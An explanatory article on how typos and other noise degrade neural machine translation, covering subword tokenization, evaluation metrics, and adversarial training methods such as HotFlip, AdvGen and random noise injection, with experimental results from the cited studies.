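# Adversarial training against noise in neural machine translation, and its need for gold translations

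## What does noise do to a translation model?

Neural machine translation uses a single large neural network, trained on examples, to translate text. It displaced the older statistical methods in the second half of the 2010s, and many commercial translation services now use it. The training examples are mostly clean, edited sentences, but users type quickly, misspell, abbreviate and write in dialect. Researchers call such departures from standard written text "noise". A common remedy is adversarial training, in which developers alter source sentences in the training data, for instance by adding typos, and train the model to translate the altered sentences too. Each altered sentence needs a correct translation as its target, and much of the subject concerns where that translation comes from.

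The best-known measurements of the problem come from models built between 2017 and 2020. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested three systems, and all three lost more than half of their score on text containing real human errors. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, found newer models far more robust to noise. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open language models and found that typos still lowered their results.

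### How the model learns to translate

A translation model learns from parallel data, a large collection of sentences in one language, each paired with its translation in another. In *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020) used 2.9 million sentence pairs for English and Finnish and 29.3 million for English and German. The sentence to translate is the source sentence, x. The translation that counts as correct, normally made by a person, is the gold translation or reference, y.

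*Neural Machine Translation* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual design, which has an encoder and a decoder. An embedding layer turns each unit of the source sentence into a vector, a list of numbers. The encoder combines these vectors so that each carries information about the rest of the sentence. The decoder then produces the translation from left to right, one unit at a time. At each step it computes a score for every entry in the target vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A mechanism called attention gives most weight at each step to the source vectors that matter for the next word. Many large language models have no separate encoder, and the source sentence is part of the text that the decoder continues.

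Either way, the probability of a whole translation is a product with one factor for each target word:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}, x)

Each factor depends on the source sentence and on all the target words before the current one, which together form the target prefix. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the gold translations probable. In practice it lowers the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of that product:

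loss = −log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | y₁, x) − … − log P(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}, x)

Suppose the gold translation is "It certainly seems probable" and the model gives its four words the probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. The product is 0.02 and the loss, with natural logarithms, is 3.9. If a misspelling in the source pushed the probability of "seems" down from 0.5 to 0.01 and left the rest alone, the loss would double to 7.8. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out the full stop and the marker that ends a sentence.)

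During training, the prefix comes from the gold translation. When the model has to predict "seems", the decoder receives "It certainly", even if the model would have predicted different words. The gold translation therefore supplies both the right answers and the context for predicting them. When the model is in use, there is no gold translation, so the decoder continues from its own earlier words. It may take the most probable word at each step, or it may keep several candidate translations and extend the best of them, which is called beam search. A wrong word early on then becomes part of the prefix for everything after it.

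### Why one letter matters

In an example from Niu and colleagues, their model translated the Finnish sentence *Se kyllä tuntuu sangen luultavalta* well, as "It certainly seems very likely" (the reference is "It certainly seems probable"). They then replaced the n in *tuntuu* ("seems") with m, its neighbour on the keyboard, to make *tumtuu*. The same model translated the altered sentence as "It will probably darken quite probably."

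The damage goes beyond the misspelled word. "Certainly" is missing, the tense has changed and "probably" appears twice, although the Finnish for those parts of the sentence is unchanged. Both halves of the model can spread an error, the encoder by mixing each word's vector with its neighbours' and the decoder by basing each new word on those it has already produced. The "darken" probably comes from a resemblance to *tumma*, the Finnish for "dark". The output still consists of English words in an English order, so a reader who knows no Finnish can't easily tell which part is wrong.

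Much of the effect of noise comes from how the model divides up text. A vocabulary of whole words could never be complete, so most systems use subword units, which are words or fragments of words. The dominant method at the time was byte-pair encoding (BPE), explained in *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019). It starts from single characters, counts all adjacent pairs in a body of text, and joins the most frequent pair into a new unit. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, recording every merge in order. To segment a new word, the program splits it into characters and applies the recorded merges, earliest first, until none fits. This reassembles frequent words whole but leaves rare ones in several pieces.

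A typo interrupts that reassembly, because any merge that needed the missing or misplaced letter no longer applies. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) give the example of "doctor", a single unit in many vocabularies, mistyped as "doctro". GPT-4o's segmenter splits the typo into "doct" and "ro", and Llama 3.2's splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". Each unit has its own vector, and nothing in the design makes the vectors for "doct" and "ro" add up to anything like the vector for "doctor". Training does little to connect them, because standard BPE always splits a given word in the same way, so the model never sees "doctor" in pieces. Provilkov and colleagues also found that models learn poor representations of the fragments that make up rare words. A misplaced space can also produce misleading units. When the Turkish *gün sayısı* ("day count") is typed as *güns ayısı*, one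 vocabulary splits it into *gün*, *s*, *ay* and *ısı*, and the last two are the words for "moon" and "heat".

Typos split words into more pieces. For a small English-to-French model, Peters and Martins found an average of 1.25 pieces per English word in clean text and 2.71 in the same text with keyboard typos. Even deleting letters makes the sequence of pieces longer. Very common misspellings can avoid being split. If the text used to build the vocabulary contains "teh" often enough, "teh" becomes a single piece.

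Fragmentation cannot fully explain these failures, because models that work letter by letter have no subword vocabulary and still fail. Belinkov and Bisk gave their systems a German version of the internet joke in which every word has its inner letters scrambled. A native speaker who did not know the joke translated it without trouble. A BPE-based system copied most of the scrambled words into its output unchanged, while a purely character-based one produced the phrase "one of the most important features of the Cambridge Universtten" twice. A character-based model learns from clean text which letter sequences carry which meanings, and scrambling destroys those sequences. More recent evidence mildly favours working below the word. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models that differed only in how they segment text, then tested them on multiple-choice questions with added noise. The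 byte-level model lost 18% of its accuracy on average across the noise tests, against 25% for the worst of the others, but two models with ordinary vocabularies did equally well. These figures come from question answering, so they carry over to translation only loosely.

### Kinds of noise

Researchers either generate errors with a program (synthetic noise) or collect errors that people have made (natural noise). Synthetic noise consists of simple operations on letters. Most of the examples below come from Belinkov and Bisk or from Zhao and colleagues.

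| Kind of noise | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Two adjacent letters trade places | noise → nosie |
| Middle scramble | All letters except the first and last change order | noise → nisoe |
| Full scramble | All letters change order | noise → iones |
| Keyboard typo | A letter gives way to one on an adjacent key | noise → noide |
| Omission | A letter drops out | colorless → coorless |
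| Insertion | An extra letter slips in | green → greenm |
| Case change | A sentence goes into capitals, lower case or title case | noise → NOISE |

The amount of noise matters as much as the kind. Belinkov and Bisk put one swap into every word of four letters or more, but few real writers make that many errors. Niu and colleagues misspelled each word with a probability of one in ten. Noise also varies in realism. Zhao and colleagues wrote a typo generator that follows each language's keyboard layout, prefers longer words and later positions in the word, and swaps two letters only when different hands type them. English-speaking judges found an average of 10 of 15 sentences from this generator natural, compared with fewer than 5 of 15 when the program made the same kinds of error but ignored the keyboard.

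Natural misspellings are harder to obtain. Belinkov and Bisk had no parallel data with genuine errors, so they built look-up tables of errors from other sources and substituted them into clean sentences wherever a word had an entry. The French errors came from corrections in Wikipedia's edit histories, mostly of wrong accents, homophones and verb endings. The Czech errors came from essays by non-native speakers, and the German ones from both Wikipedia revisions and learners' writing. The tables covered between 40% and 51% of the words in the test sets. Many of these errors reflect what the writer believes the right form to be, rather than typing slips, so a program that shuffles letters will seldom produce them.

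Another kind of noise comes from slang and social media habits, such as abbreviations, emoji, letters repeated for emphasis, and colloquial grammar. "Noise" is a loose term here because, as Peters and Martins point out, social media text does not necessarily contain many errors. In scanned documents, similar shapes get confused, such as a zero for a capital O.

Unlike all of these, speech-recognition errors are usually spelled correctly. A recogniser chooses among real words, so its mistakes tend to be other words that sound similar, such as "weak" for "week". The tokenizer doesn't split these words into fragments, but the errors can do as much harm, and they can be corrected only from context. When Altıntaş and colleagues replaced "week" with "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, 6 of their 14 models answered incorrectly, although both words were single tokens in the models'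 vocabularies.

### How to read the scores

Three automatic scores recur in this research. BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100, measures how many of a translation's word sequences, from one to four words long, also occur in the reference, and it penalizes translations that are too short. chrF does much the same with sequences of characters. COMET, which Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) introduced in *COMET*, is a neural model trained on human ratings of past translations. It uses the source sentence, the translation and the reference to predict the rating a person would give.

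The Finnish sentence shows how the metrics differ. Three of the five words in "It certainly seems very likely" match the reference. BLEU gives no credit for "very likely" because the reference has "probable", though a human judge would hardly mind. Of the six words in "It will probably darken quite probably", only "It" matches. chrF would give that bad translation slightly more credit than BLEU does, because "probably" shares most of its letters with "probable". COMET can in principle recognise a paraphrase, which is one reason researchers prefer it in newer work.

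A one-point gain in BLEU does not mean the same as a one-point gain in COMET. According to *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024), a gain of 0.56 on the 2022 version of COMET, with scores multiplied by 100, is about as trustworthy as a gain of 2.34 BLEU. In both cases, human judges would agree about 80% of the time on which system is better. No BLEU difference, however large, reached 90% agreement in that analysis. COMET scores also bunch together near the top. On clean test sentences, all the models that Peters and Martins compared scored between 84 and 90. For noisy input, they gave COMET the clean source sentence so that typos would not affect the scoring.

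It also helps to distinguish a model's score on noisy text from how far noise lowers its score. Niu and colleagues imagine one model that falls from 40 BLEU to 38 under noise and another that stays at 37. The first is still the better choice for noisy text, but it is more sensitive to noise. Niu and colleagues therefore divide the noisy score by the clean one. With one word in ten misspelled, their standard BPE model for Finnish to English fell from 24.3 BLEU to 21.3, keeping 87% of its score. The English-to-German model fell from 39.7 to 29.4 and kept only 74%, even though it had ten times as much training data.

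### The 2017 arrest

The standard example of the harm a mistranslation can do comes from the West Bank. On 15 October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself next to a bulldozer in the settlement of Beitar Illit, with a greeting in Arabic. Facebook's automatic translation rendered "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, as Smith (2017) reported in the *Independent* article *Israel police mistakenly arrest Palestinian man for writing 'good morning' on Facebook*. Police arrested the man on suspicion of incitement and released him a few hours later. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. A police spokeswoman confirmed the arrest to the *Times of Israel*. Magid (2017) reported in that newspaper's article *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* that the bulldozer had heightened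 suspicion because attackers had used such vehicles before.

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) open *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* with this story, and say that the system mistook the Arabic word for another that differs by one character. This explanation may be right, but it is a conjecture. In the comments on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, Arabic speakers identified the word as a correctly written colloquial greeting, roughly "may He give them a good morning". One suggested that the system had confused it with a verb meaning "slaughter". Another commenter found that unlikely, because the output had the milder "hurt", and proposed a different verb with one letter fewer. A third pointed to a rare dictionary sense of the greeting's own verb, "to attack in the morning".

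In all of these accounts, the man typed what he meant to type. The case is therefore better evidence for the general worry about single letters and unfamiliar words than for any particular remedy for typos. If the one-letter explanation is correct, the system mistook a real word for another that differs by one letter. Training a model to translate such pairs the same way could make that kind of mistake more likely.

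## How is a translation model trained on adversarial inputs?

Adversarial training searches for a small change to a source sentence that makes the model translate it badly, then updates the model's parameters to make the correct translation of the changed sentence more probable. Both steps are repeated throughout training because each update alters which changes harm the translation most. Methods differ mainly in how they search. Some pick changes at random, while others use the model's gradients to look for the most harmful ones.

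### The objective

The standard formula comes from image recognition, where Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as two nested problems. For translation it becomes:

minimise over θ: the average over all pairs (x, y) of [ the maximum over x' near x of loss(x', y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The expression in brackets is a search, with θ held fixed, for the permitted alteration of x that gives the highest loss on the gold translation y. This altered sentence is x'. The minimisation then changes θ to lower the loss on x'. In practice, a developer replaces x with x' and runs an ordinary training step. The translation y stays the same, on the assumption that x' still means what x meant.

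The formula is attractive mainly because a good solution guarantees that no permitted alteration can make the model fail badly, since even the highest loss among them is low. It is hard to apply to text for two reasons. First, "near" is hard to define. A developer can change every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see, but a reader notices a single changed letter, and a single changed word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers therefore limit the number of edits, or allow only replacement words that fit the context. Second, there are too many candidates to try at every training step. A sentence of 100 letters has 2,500 variants with one letter replaced and about 2.5 billion with three replaced. Practical methods therefore approximate the maximum, and may miss alterations that cause a higher loss than the ones they find.

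*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still defines the objective of robust training by the worst case in the neighbourhood of each data point. It adds that adversarial training strengthens a model against the types of attack used in training.

Developers seldom train on the worst case alone. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, combined the loss on clean images with the loss on altered ones, and Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, used the same combination for translation:

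(1 − α) · loss(x, y) + α · loss(x', y)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. In the invented Finnish example, the loss was 3.9 for the clean sentence and 7.8 for the misspelled one, so with α at 0.5 the combined loss is 5.85. The misspelled sentence also has more influence on how the model learns the word "seems". With a softmax output, the size of the gradient on the correct word's score is proportional to one minus the word's probability. "Seems" had a probability of 0.01 for the misspelled sentence and 0.5 for the clean one, which gives 0.99 and 0.5 before the equal weights halve both.

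Goodfellow and colleagues set α to 0.5 because their first guess worked well enough. Michel and colleagues compared it with 1.0, which trains the model only on altered sentences. They trained small word-based models on transcripts of TED talks and changed three words per sentence. When the replacements could be any word in the vocabulary, the German-to-English model's score on clean text fell from 28.6 BLEU to 27.1 with α at 1.0, but only to 28.3 with α at 0.5. When the changes were swaps of neighbouring letters, the score barely fell even with α at 1.0 (to 28.5), and this setting gave better protection than 0.5. An attack with swapped letters lowered the ordinary model's chrF score by 25%, compared with 20% after training at 0.5 and 17% after training at 1.0. The right weight therefore depends on the kind of alteration. Michel and colleagues suspect that unrestricted replacements did harm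 because y was often no longer an acceptable translation of the altered sentence.

### Random changes

The method that takes the least compute skips the search. A program draws x' at random, and an average over random alterations replaces the maximum in the formula. This is the black-box form of the training, since the program needs no access to the model's parameters or gradients.

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) added random spelling errors to the training text. Their program left each word unchanged with a probability of 60%, and otherwise deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped a letter, with a probability of 10% for each. It generated new errors on every pass through the data, so the model was trained on many misspelled versions of the same sentence. They tested a German-to-English model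 on text in which 39% of the words contained misspellings made by people. It scored 23.3 BLEU, compared with 12.5 for a model trained without noise. On clean text, the noise-trained model lost 0.7 points.

In theory, random noise should be an inefficient way to prepare a model for the worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that noise with a mean of zero has, on average, no component in the direction that raises the loss. Much of it has no effect on the loss, and some of it makes the input easier. They describe adversarial training as a way to find the hard examples among the noisy ones. Their experiment with handwritten digits supports this argument. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial images. Two versions trained with random pixel noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, but training on adversarial images lowered the error to 17.9%.

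The argument only partly applies to typos. Random pixel noise is as likely to help as to hurt, but a random typo usually hurts because it breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Searching for harmful errors therefore adds less in text than in images, at least when each word may receive an error.

### Searching with the gradient

A white-box search uses the model's parameters to estimate which change would raise the loss most. Training already relies on backpropagation, a procedure that works backwards through the network and computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. The same procedure can continue to the input and compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each number of a word's vector. These slopes form the gradient, g. If a replacement word has the vector e' and the original word has the vector e, a first-order (straight-line) estimate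 of the change in loss is the dot product of the difference with the gradient:

loss(x') − loss(x) ≈ (e' − e) · g

Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the word's vector is (1.0, 0.5) and the gradient is (0.4, −0.2). The loss should therefore rise if the first number grows or the second one shrinks. Consider two candidate replacements:

| Candidate vector | Difference from the original word | Estimated change in loss |
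|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.4) | (0.5, −0.1) | 0.5 × 0.4 + (−0.1) × (−0.2) = 0.22 |
| (0.8, 1.0) | (−0.2, 0.5) | (−0.2) × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.18 |

The search picks (1.5, 0.4), which should raise the loss by 0.22. The other candidate should make the sentence slightly easier to translate.

A complete training step then runs as follows:

1. The program runs the model on the clean pair (x, y) and computes the loss.
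2. Backpropagation yields the gradient for every word vector in x.
3. The program scores each permitted replacement at each position with the dot product.
4. It puts the highest-scoring replacement into the sentence, which gives x'.
5. It runs the model on (x', y), combines this loss with the clean one, and updates the parameters.

Estimating the losses takes far less computation than measuring them. Michel and colleagues used a vocabulary of 40,000 words, so a 20-word sentence has about 800,000 possible single-word replacements. Measuring each loss exactly would require running the model about 800,000 times, while the estimate needs one forward run, one backward run and a matrix multiplication. To change three words, they took the three best-scoring replacements at once instead of recomputing the gradient after each change. Their training took less than twice as long as usual.

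The straight-line estimate of the loss is accurate only close to the original word's vector, and another word's vector may be far away. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi and colleagues checked the estimate on German test sentences by replacing the most promising letter in every word and comparing the predicted rise in loss with the actual one. The rank correlation was 0.61, so the estimate can sort promising changes from poor ones but often gets the order wrong. Partly for this reason, Michel and colleagues also tried a search that considers only the ten words whose vectors are nearest to the original word's.

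Subword vocabularies also complicate gradient-based search. Changing one letter may make the tokenizer split the word into different pieces, and the gradient for the old pieces is then a poor guide. A search can instead replace one piece with another, but the results may not look like anything a person would type. In *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev, 2023), for example, a gradient search turned "Cars get many more miles to the gallon" into "Cars get many more miles to the ormoneon", and the Russian translation ended with the word for "hormone".

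Burnyshev and colleagues compared such searches with simple letter errors on two Transformer models, measuring how much more the translation changed than the source sentence did. By chrF, on a scale of 0 to 1, the difference was 0.25 for simple letter errors and 0.13 for the gradient search. They found the models only slightly vulnerable overall, since the translation usually changed about as much as the input. Their gradient search had to keep replacements close to the original pieces, which limited the harm it could do. Even so, their results give little reason to prefer a computationally heavy search for imitating typos in a subword model.

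### Editing letters

Models that read single letters avoid the problem of changing pieces, and the first white-box training for translation used such models. The method extends one that *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) applied to a text classifier. *HotFlip* represented each letter as a list with a 1 for that letter and a 0 for every other letter of the alphabet. Replacing n with m, as in *tuntuu* and *tumtuu*, subtracts 1 from the entry for n and adds 1 to the entry for m. The dot product then reduces to the slope at m minus the slope at n. If these slopes were 0.3 and 0.1, the replacement should raise the loss by 0.2.

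For translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues used four kinds of edit: flips, which replace one character with another, swaps, deletions and insertions. They expressed the last three as combinations of flips. A swap consists of two flips. A deletion moves the rest of the word to the left, so removing the o from "noise" takes four: o becomes i, i becomes s, s becomes e, and the final e becomes a blank. An insertion moves letters to the right in the same way. The score of an edit is the sum of the scores of its flips. This sum is a directional derivative, the slope of the loss in the direction of that edit. Longer edits add up more terms, so they tried scaling the scores by length, but found that it made little difference.

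The program can search for several edits in three ways. A greedy search makes the best edit in the whole sentence, recomputes the gradient and repeats. A beam search does the same with several partly edited versions in parallel. A one-shot search picks the best edit for every word at once, assuming the other words stay the same, and needs only one forward and one backward pass. It finds weaker attacks but is fast enough for training, which took about three times as long as usual. Each edit also had to produce a string outside the model's vocabulary, which excludes changes such as *nacht* ("night") to *nackt* ("naked") that would change the correct translation.

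The experiments used French, German and Czech TED talks with English translations, with 122,000 to 235,000 sentence pairs per language. When the aim was only to damage the translation, choosing edits by gradient was not much better than choosing them at random. With one edit in every word, the French model's score fell to between 4.3 and 5.0 BLEU with gradient-based edits, and to between 4.9 and 7.0 with random ones. For swaps in German, random choice did slightly more damage. The gradient was far more useful for a specific goal such as removing a particular word from the translation. For French, that took an average of 1.9 changed letters with the gradient and 7.7 without it. In one example, changing *Psychotherapeut* to *Psy6hothearpeiut* turned "therapist" in the English output into "psychopath".

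Ebrahimi and colleagues compared training on edits chosen using the gradient with training on random edits of the same four kinds. They set the proportions based on errors people had made, since the four edits could reproduce 80% of these errors in German, 70% in French and 64% in Czech. They also tested the mixture that had worked best for Belinkov and Bisk, and an "ensemble" in which half of the altered examples came from the white-box search and half from scrambled words and natural errors. The table gives the BLEU scores for French to English.

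| Altered sentences in training | Clean text | Natural errors | Keyboard typos | Full scramble | Random edits | White-box edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 19.2 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Random edits | 34.5 | 21.6 | 28.5 | 6.8 | 32.6 | 13.6 |
| White-box edits | 37.2 | 23.7 | 31.2 | 7.8 | 32.7 | 31.9 |
| Scrambles, keyboard typos, natural errors | 34.6 | 30.7 | 32.8 | 34.0 | 12.1 | 7.1 |
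| Ensemble | 37.8 | 30.3 | 29.4 | 34.4 | 32.0 | 30.0 |

White-box training beat random training on every test in French, German and Czech, though the two scored almost the same on random edits. The widest gap is in the last column, where white-box training scored 31.9 against 13.6 in French, 26.5 against 10.8 in German, and 19.4 against 8.6 in Czech. This comparison probably overstates the white-box model's advantage, because its test sentences were clean before the attack, while the other model's already contained random edits.

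On errors that people had really made, white-box training led by only 1.4 to 2.1 points in the three languages, and it led by more than that on clean text. Dividing the score on natural errors by the score on clean text, as Niu and colleagues recommend, removes most of the advantage:

| Share of the clean score kept on natural errors | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altered sentences | 51% | 54% | 51% |
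| Random edits | 63% | 72% | 63% |
| White-box edits | 64% | 68% | 61% |

Training on random edits and training on edits chosen by gradient search both made the models much less sensitive to human errors, and the gradient search gave no consistent further improvement. The model trained with gradient search (the white-box model) avoided most of the loss on clean text, but the search may not be the cause. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained that model on clean and altered sentences together because its score on clean text suffered otherwise, and they do not say whether the random-edit model also received clean sentences.

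The results for the *HotFlip* classifier favour the gradient more clearly, although the task was to sort news items by topic. An attack fooled the ordinary classifier 98% of the time. The attack still succeeded 96% of the time after training on random replacements, and 69% after white-box training. Error on clean items fell from 8.3% to 7.7% with white-box training and rose to 8.6% with random training. *HotFlip* also explains why the success rate remained high. The attacker used a beam search, while training used a faster but weaker search, so the worst cases in training were milder than those in the test.

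### Replacing words and disturbing the prefix

White-box training can also change whole words, often to improve the model in general rather than to make it resist typos. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, developed such a method for the Transformer, the design behind most current translation systems. Their search function, AdvGen, randomly picks positions in the source sentence, a quarter of them in most experiments. For each position, a language model that reads the context on both sides proposes the ten most probable words. AdvGen then chooses the candidate whose difference from the original word is closest in direction to the gradient.

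Cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, measures direction. In the worked example above, the two candidates would score 0.96 and −0.75, so the choice would be the same. In other cases the choice can differ because cosine similarity ignores how far away a word is, so a near neighbour in the right direction can beat a distant word with a larger dot product. The language model shortens the list of candidates from tens of thousands to ten and favours words that fit the sentence, although a word that fits does not always have the same meaning.

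The "doubly" in the title means that the method also alters the decoder's input. Cheng and colleagues ran AdvGen on the gold prefix too, so the decoder might receive "It surely" in place of "It certainly" and would still have to predict "seems". This prepares the decoder for its own mistakes in ordinary use. AdvGen picks positions in the prefix at random but favors target words that the attention mechanism links to the altered source words, since errors are most likely there. The new loss is −log P(y | x', z'), where z' is the altered prefix. Cheng and colleagues added it to the clean loss at full weight, together with the losses of two language models trained alongside the translation model. The search function added at most 20% to the training time.

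The method raised BLEU considerably on clean test sets. For Chinese to English, with 1.2 million training sentence pairs, the average gain was 2.25 points and the largest was 2.8, from 43.7 to 46.5. For English to German, with 4.5 million pairs, the smaller Transformer improved from 27.3 to 28.3 and the larger one from 28.4 to 30.0. The choice of replacement words seems to matter. On the Chinese validation set, the ordinary model scored 44.6, a model trained with random word replacements in both languages scored 45.5, and the adversarial model scored 47.0.

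Cheng and colleagues also tested the method with parts switched off. The language-model losses alone brought the validation score to 45.1. Altered source sentences raised it only to 45.2, while altered prefixes with the source unchanged raised it to 46.3. All parts together reached 47.0. Most of the benefit on clean text thus came from training on altered prefixes. Replacing half of the source words while leaving the prefix intact gave a score of 44.3, below that of the ordinary model.

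For the noisy test, the authors replaced 5%, 10% or 15% of the words in the Chinese validation set with words that had similar vectors. They generated 100 versions of each sentence and kept the one a language model rated most natural.

| Share of words replaced | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 44.6 | 41.5 | 38.8 | 35.7 |
| Adversarial training | 47.0 | 44.2 | 41.7 | 39.9 |

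The adversarial model's lead over the ordinary model grew from 2.4 points on clean text to 4.2 points at the highest noise level, where it kept 85% of its clean score and the ordinary model kept 80%. Its output was also more stable under noise. When each model's translation of the clean sentence was used as the reference for its translation of the noisy one, the adversarial model scored 60.7 BLEU at the highest noise level and the ordinary model scored 52.5. The noise consisted entirely of correctly spelled words that resemble the originals, much like the changes in training, so the test doesn't measure how well either model handles typos.

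*AdvAug* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up from Google, criticised the 2019 method's altered sentences as unnatural and not ideal for training. It generated two altered versions of the same sentence and trained on a blend of their vectors, λe(x') + (1 − λ)e(x''), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1. The blend matches no actual sentence, but it lies between two sentences that should share a translation. AdvAug scored up to 4.9 BLEU higher than the ordinary Transformer and up to 3.3 higher than the 2019 method, again on standard test sets.

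### Searches without a gradient

Some newer work searches without gradients, by trying out changes. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)*, trained systems that translate speech directly into text in another language. They focused on wrong word forms, as in "you bring us happy" for "happiness", which are common among non-native speakers. Their program tries other forms of each noun, verb and adjective and keeps those that damage the translation most. The target remains the translation of the original, correct sentence.

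Recording or synthesising speech with these errors would be expensive, so Issam and colleagues first trained the system to give spoken and written words similar vectors. They could then insert the vector of a written "happy" into a spoken sentence. Across four language pairs, this raised the score on speech with wrong word forms by an average of 3.4 BLEU over a standard system. It lowered the score on the original test recordings by 0.6 points compared with the same system before the adversarial stage. Training directly on synthetic speech with errors gave another 1.4 points of protection, but lowered the score on the original recordings by 3.6 points compared with the standard system. A stronger system built on a pre-trained translation model still lost 5.2 points to the attack, and adversarial training raised its score under attack by 4.4 points.

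A language model can also learn to do the search. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite English texts so that translation systems would handle them badly. The model writes several versions of a text, two systems translate each version into Italian, and the translations are scored by a variant of COMET that needs no reference translation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for versions whose translations score low, and also for correct grammar and for staying close to the original in meaning and length. On texts from the 2025 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition, the rewrites lowered the average score from 0.63 to 0.48 on a scale of 0 to 1. Rewrites by the same Llama model, given the same instructions but not this training, averaged 0.64.

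These rewrites are hard to translate but not noisy, with an average of 1.4 grammatical errors per text compared with 3.5 in the originals. The search can go wrong if it runs too long. After 3,500 steps, the model had settled on a few phrases that reliably confused the translators, and "high high" occurred 1,965 times in its output. Zogaj and colleagues intend the rewrites as test material and did not train a translator on them. Their reward requires only a rough similarity in meaning, so a developer who wanted to train on the rewrites could not simply reuse the translations of the originals.

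## Does training on one kind of noise protect against others?

A model trained on one kind of noise usually translates text with that noise much better, and text with other kinds only slightly better, if at all. The main exceptions are kinds of noise similar to the one it was trained on. This matters because developers can generate any amount of synthetic noise but seldom know what mistakes their users will make. To study this, researchers train several copies of a model, each on a different kind of noise, and test every copy on every kind.

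### Scrambles, typos and human errors

Belinkov and Bisk ran the best-known experiment of this sort on transcripts of TED talks with English translations, using 235,000 sentence pairs for French, 210,000 for German and 122,000 for Czech. To add natural errors, they replaced words with real misspellings from their look-up tables, choosing at random when a word had several, and left the English translations unchanged. The French table had 65,156 words, with an average of 2.7 misspellings each. The German table had only 1,344 words, but those words made up 40% of the test text.

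The model in this experiment built each word's vector from its letters, using 1,000 filters that each respond to patterns in six adjacent letters. For each kind of noise, Belinkov and Bisk made one altered copy of the training text and trained on it instead of the clean text. The table gives the BLEU scores for French to English.

| Training text | Clean | Natural errors | Keyboard typos | Full scramble | Middle scramble | Swap | Average |
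|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 17.42 | 8.26 | 1.71 | 9.71 | 10.52 | 15.03 |
| Swap | 39.01 | 16.43 | 4.85 | 2.72 | 33.64 | 42.56 | 23.20 |
| Full scramble | 39.53 | 16.63 | 3.11 | 39.73 | 39.13 | 39.46 | 29.60 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.49 | 16.86 | 38.88 | 1.08 | 8.69 | 10.56 | 19.10 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 36.00 | 6.61 | 1.03 | 8.39 | 12.45 | 15.54 |
| Full scramble and keyboard typos | 39.23 | 18.71 | 38.22 | 39.13 | 38.89 | 38.85 | 35.51 |
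| All three | 36.97 | 31.77 | 35.25 | 36.64 | 36.65 | 36.92 | 35.70 |

The model trained on clean text scored 42.54 on clean text, 1.71 on fully scrambled words, 8.26 on keyboard typos and 17.42 on natural errors. Training on full scrambles raised the score on scrambles to 39.73. It also protected against swaps, which are a mild form of scrambling, but training on swaps barely helped with full scrambles. On keyboard typos, the scramble-trained model scored only 3.11, lower than the clean-trained model. Neither training on scrambles nor training on keyboard typos improved the score on natural errors. The German results were similar. Models trained only on synthetic noise scored between 13 and 16 on natural errors, compared with 14 for the clean-trained model and 35 for the one trained on natural errors.

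The filters suggest why scrambling and typos have so little in common. In the scramble-trained model, each filter gave nearly equal weight to all six letter positions, so it roughly added up the letters regardless of order. Rearranging a word's letters leaves this sum roughly the same, but a keyboard typo changes it, and a model that ignores order has less other information to identify the word. Belinkov and Bisk also built a model that averages the letter vectors of each word. Without any noise training, it scored 34.26 on French whether or not the letters were scrambled, but only 4.27 on keyboard typos.

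Mixing all three kinds of noise gave the highest average, 35.70. The average is a poor guide to usefulness, because three of the six test sets consist of rearranged letters. The model trained only on scrambles and keyboard typos averaged 35.51, yet it scored 13 points lower on natural errors.

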